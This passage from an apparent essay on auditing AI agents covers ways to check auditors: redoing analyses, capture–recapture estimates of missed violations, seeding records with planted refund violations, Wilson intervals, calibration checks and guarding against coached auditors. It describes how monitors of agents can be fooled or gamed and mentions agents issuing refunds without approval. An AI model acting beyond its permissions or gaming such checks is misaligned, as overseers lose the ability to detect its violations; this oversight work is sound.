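A second auditor can redo part of the work from the raw records without seeing the first result, which differs from rerunning the first auditor's program. Zhao reran CatchBench, a benchmark for methods that spot agents with more privileges than their task needs, and got the same output byte for byte. This confirmed the calculation, but one method's overall score of 0.654 still did not show that its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A second auditor who chose how to analyse the data would be more likely to notice that range.

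Two independent readings also give a rough estimate of how many violations both auditors missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. Suppose two auditors separately read the same 600 transcripts. The first finds 40 violations, the second finds 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 30 of the first auditor's 40, or 75%. If the second auditor also found 75% of all the violations, the total is 36 ÷ 0.75 = 48. The two lists together contain 46, so about two violations are on neither.

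The estimate assumes that a violation missed by one auditor is no harder than usual for the other to find. But both will tend to miss obscure violations, especially if they use the same AI reader, so the true number is probably higher. Both will also miss a payment that no record contains, which only a second writer could reveal.

### Planting known cases

In all these checks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Zhao proposes a test in which somebody does, but hasn't run it. The tester seeds the records with known violations and keeps a complete set of reference records that establishes the right answers. The tester then deletes fields, whole records or the independent record from the auditor's copy, and in some cases shortens a log and signs it again. For the refund audit, the planted cases might look like this:

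| What the tester does (invented) | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Adds a £150 refund with no approval, fully logged | Violation |
| Adds a similar refund with a timely approval | Complied |
| Deletes the time from an approval | Undecidable |
| Deletes an hour of the approval log | Undecidable, if a supervisor could have approved the refund in that hour |
| Removes a refund from the agent log and signs the log again | Undecidable, and the report notes that the ledger has a payment missing from the log |
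| Withholds the payment ledger from a set of records with no violations | The claim about every refund is undecidable |

The last case needs records without violations, because a single violation would contradict the claim whether or not the auditor had the ledger.

Zhao would score correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers, false verdicts of "contradicted", and the time per check. Separate scores would expose an auditor who called everything a violation, and so found every planted violation but also accused every innocent case. They would also expose one who called everything undecidable, and so never accused anyone falsely but found no violations.

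Suppose the tester plants 100 single refunds in the refund audit, with these results:

| Planted cases (invented) | Number | Reported as violations | Reported as undecidable | Cleared or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Gaps in the records | 20 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Compliant refunds | 40 | 1 | 0 | 39 |

The audit reported 34 of the 40 violations, or 85%. It recognised 15 of the 20 gaps and made four false accusations, three of them because it treated a missing record as a missing approval. Checking the 100 cases took about 18 hours, an average of 11 minutes each.

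Forty violations are too few for a precise rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

> (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.85, *n* is 40 and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives an interval of about 71% to 93%. Wilson's method also gives sensible intervals when the proportion is at or near 0% or 100%. If the audit had reported all 40 violations, the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, but Wilson's would give 91% to 100%.

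On real violations, the AI reader's estimated detection rate was 65%. The two figures can be roughly compared, because a violation that the AI reader misses rarely reaches the report. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the difference. Still, an auditor who used the detection rate on planted violations to correct the count of 180 flagged violations would estimate 212 in total, well below the 275 estimated from the random sample.

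Planted violations may be easier to find than real ones because the tester can plant only what somebody has thought of. They also tend to lack complications such as a second account or a supervisor's informal approval. The way the tester made them can also reveal them. Zhao reports that a rule based only on the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1.000 on one of CatchBench's sources, because of how the developers had built that collection. Similarly, if every planted refund had a round amount, an AI reader could learn to look for round amounts.

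The tester can make the test harder by copying violations from earlier audits, including ones that the AI reader missed, and changing only the names and amounts. The compliant cases need the same editing, so that signs of editing don't reveal which cases are violations. Before the test, the tester can also try a trivial rule, such as "flag every round amount". If the rule does well, the planted cases are too easy to recognise.

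The tester should work on a copy of the records and give a third party a sealed list of the planted cases. Otherwise, an invented violation could end up in the published count or in a supervisor's personnel file.

### Checking confidence over many reports

If an auditor labels 50 leads "likely (55–80%)", later evidence should confirm roughly 28 to 40 of them. If it confirms only 15, the auditor is overconfident. A single lead that turns out to be false doesn't necessarily mean the label was wrong. The clinical AI systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested would have failed such a check, because they were much too confident in their "lack of data" answers.

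A regulator could test intervals the same way. It could take 40 reports on small groups of runs, pay people to read every run, and count how many of the 95% intervals contained the true number of violations. About 38 of the 40 should contain it. An auditor could pass this test by giving very wide intervals, so the regulator should also publish their typical width.

The difficulty is finding out what was true. Companies are more likely to investigate the leads that look serious, so the leads with a known outcome won't be typical of the rest. The regulator can avoid this bias by choosing at random which leads to investigate and paying for the work.

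### Cost, coaching and confidential records

Doing all six checks on every report would be wasteful, and might cost more than the audit was worth. Instead, a program can check every report, and people can check the auditors from time to time. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes periodic inspections in the US, where the PCAOB must inspect audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The FRC inspects some small firms only once in six years, and now puts more emphasis on whether a firm's own quality controls work. A regulator of agent audits could use the same approach and reserve planted cases for auditors whose reports matter most.

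Auditors may also learn the test instead of getting better at the work. In 2024, KPMG Netherlands agreed to pay a $25 million penalty over allegations that it had let employees cheat widely on internal training exams and had misinformed regulators, Compliance Week reports. Auditors could share a fixed set of planted cases just as easily, so the tester can use new cases each time and not announce tests in advance. The PCAOB selects some audits at random, also to stay unpredictable. Some coaching does no harm, though, because auditors who look harder for missing approvals when they expect planted ones will also find more real ones.

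Confidential records are the hardest obstacle, because the operator may not let outsiders read its customers' messages. An inspector with a legal right of access can read them and publish only the result, but the public then has to trust the inspector. The PCAOB's report on Deloitte, for example, calls one client "Issuer A" and gives only its industry. By law, the PCAOB must also keep its exchanges with firms about draft findings private, so outsiders can't find out whether the fall to 8% is real.

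As a partial remedy, CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the audit committees of the firms' clients ask to see any draft findings left out of the published version, since the rules don't prohibit firms from sharing them. A company that buys an agent could require the same disclosure in its contract. It could then send an outside reviewer to the operator's offices to judge a random sample of cases from the records, and publish how often the reviewer and the auditor agreed.
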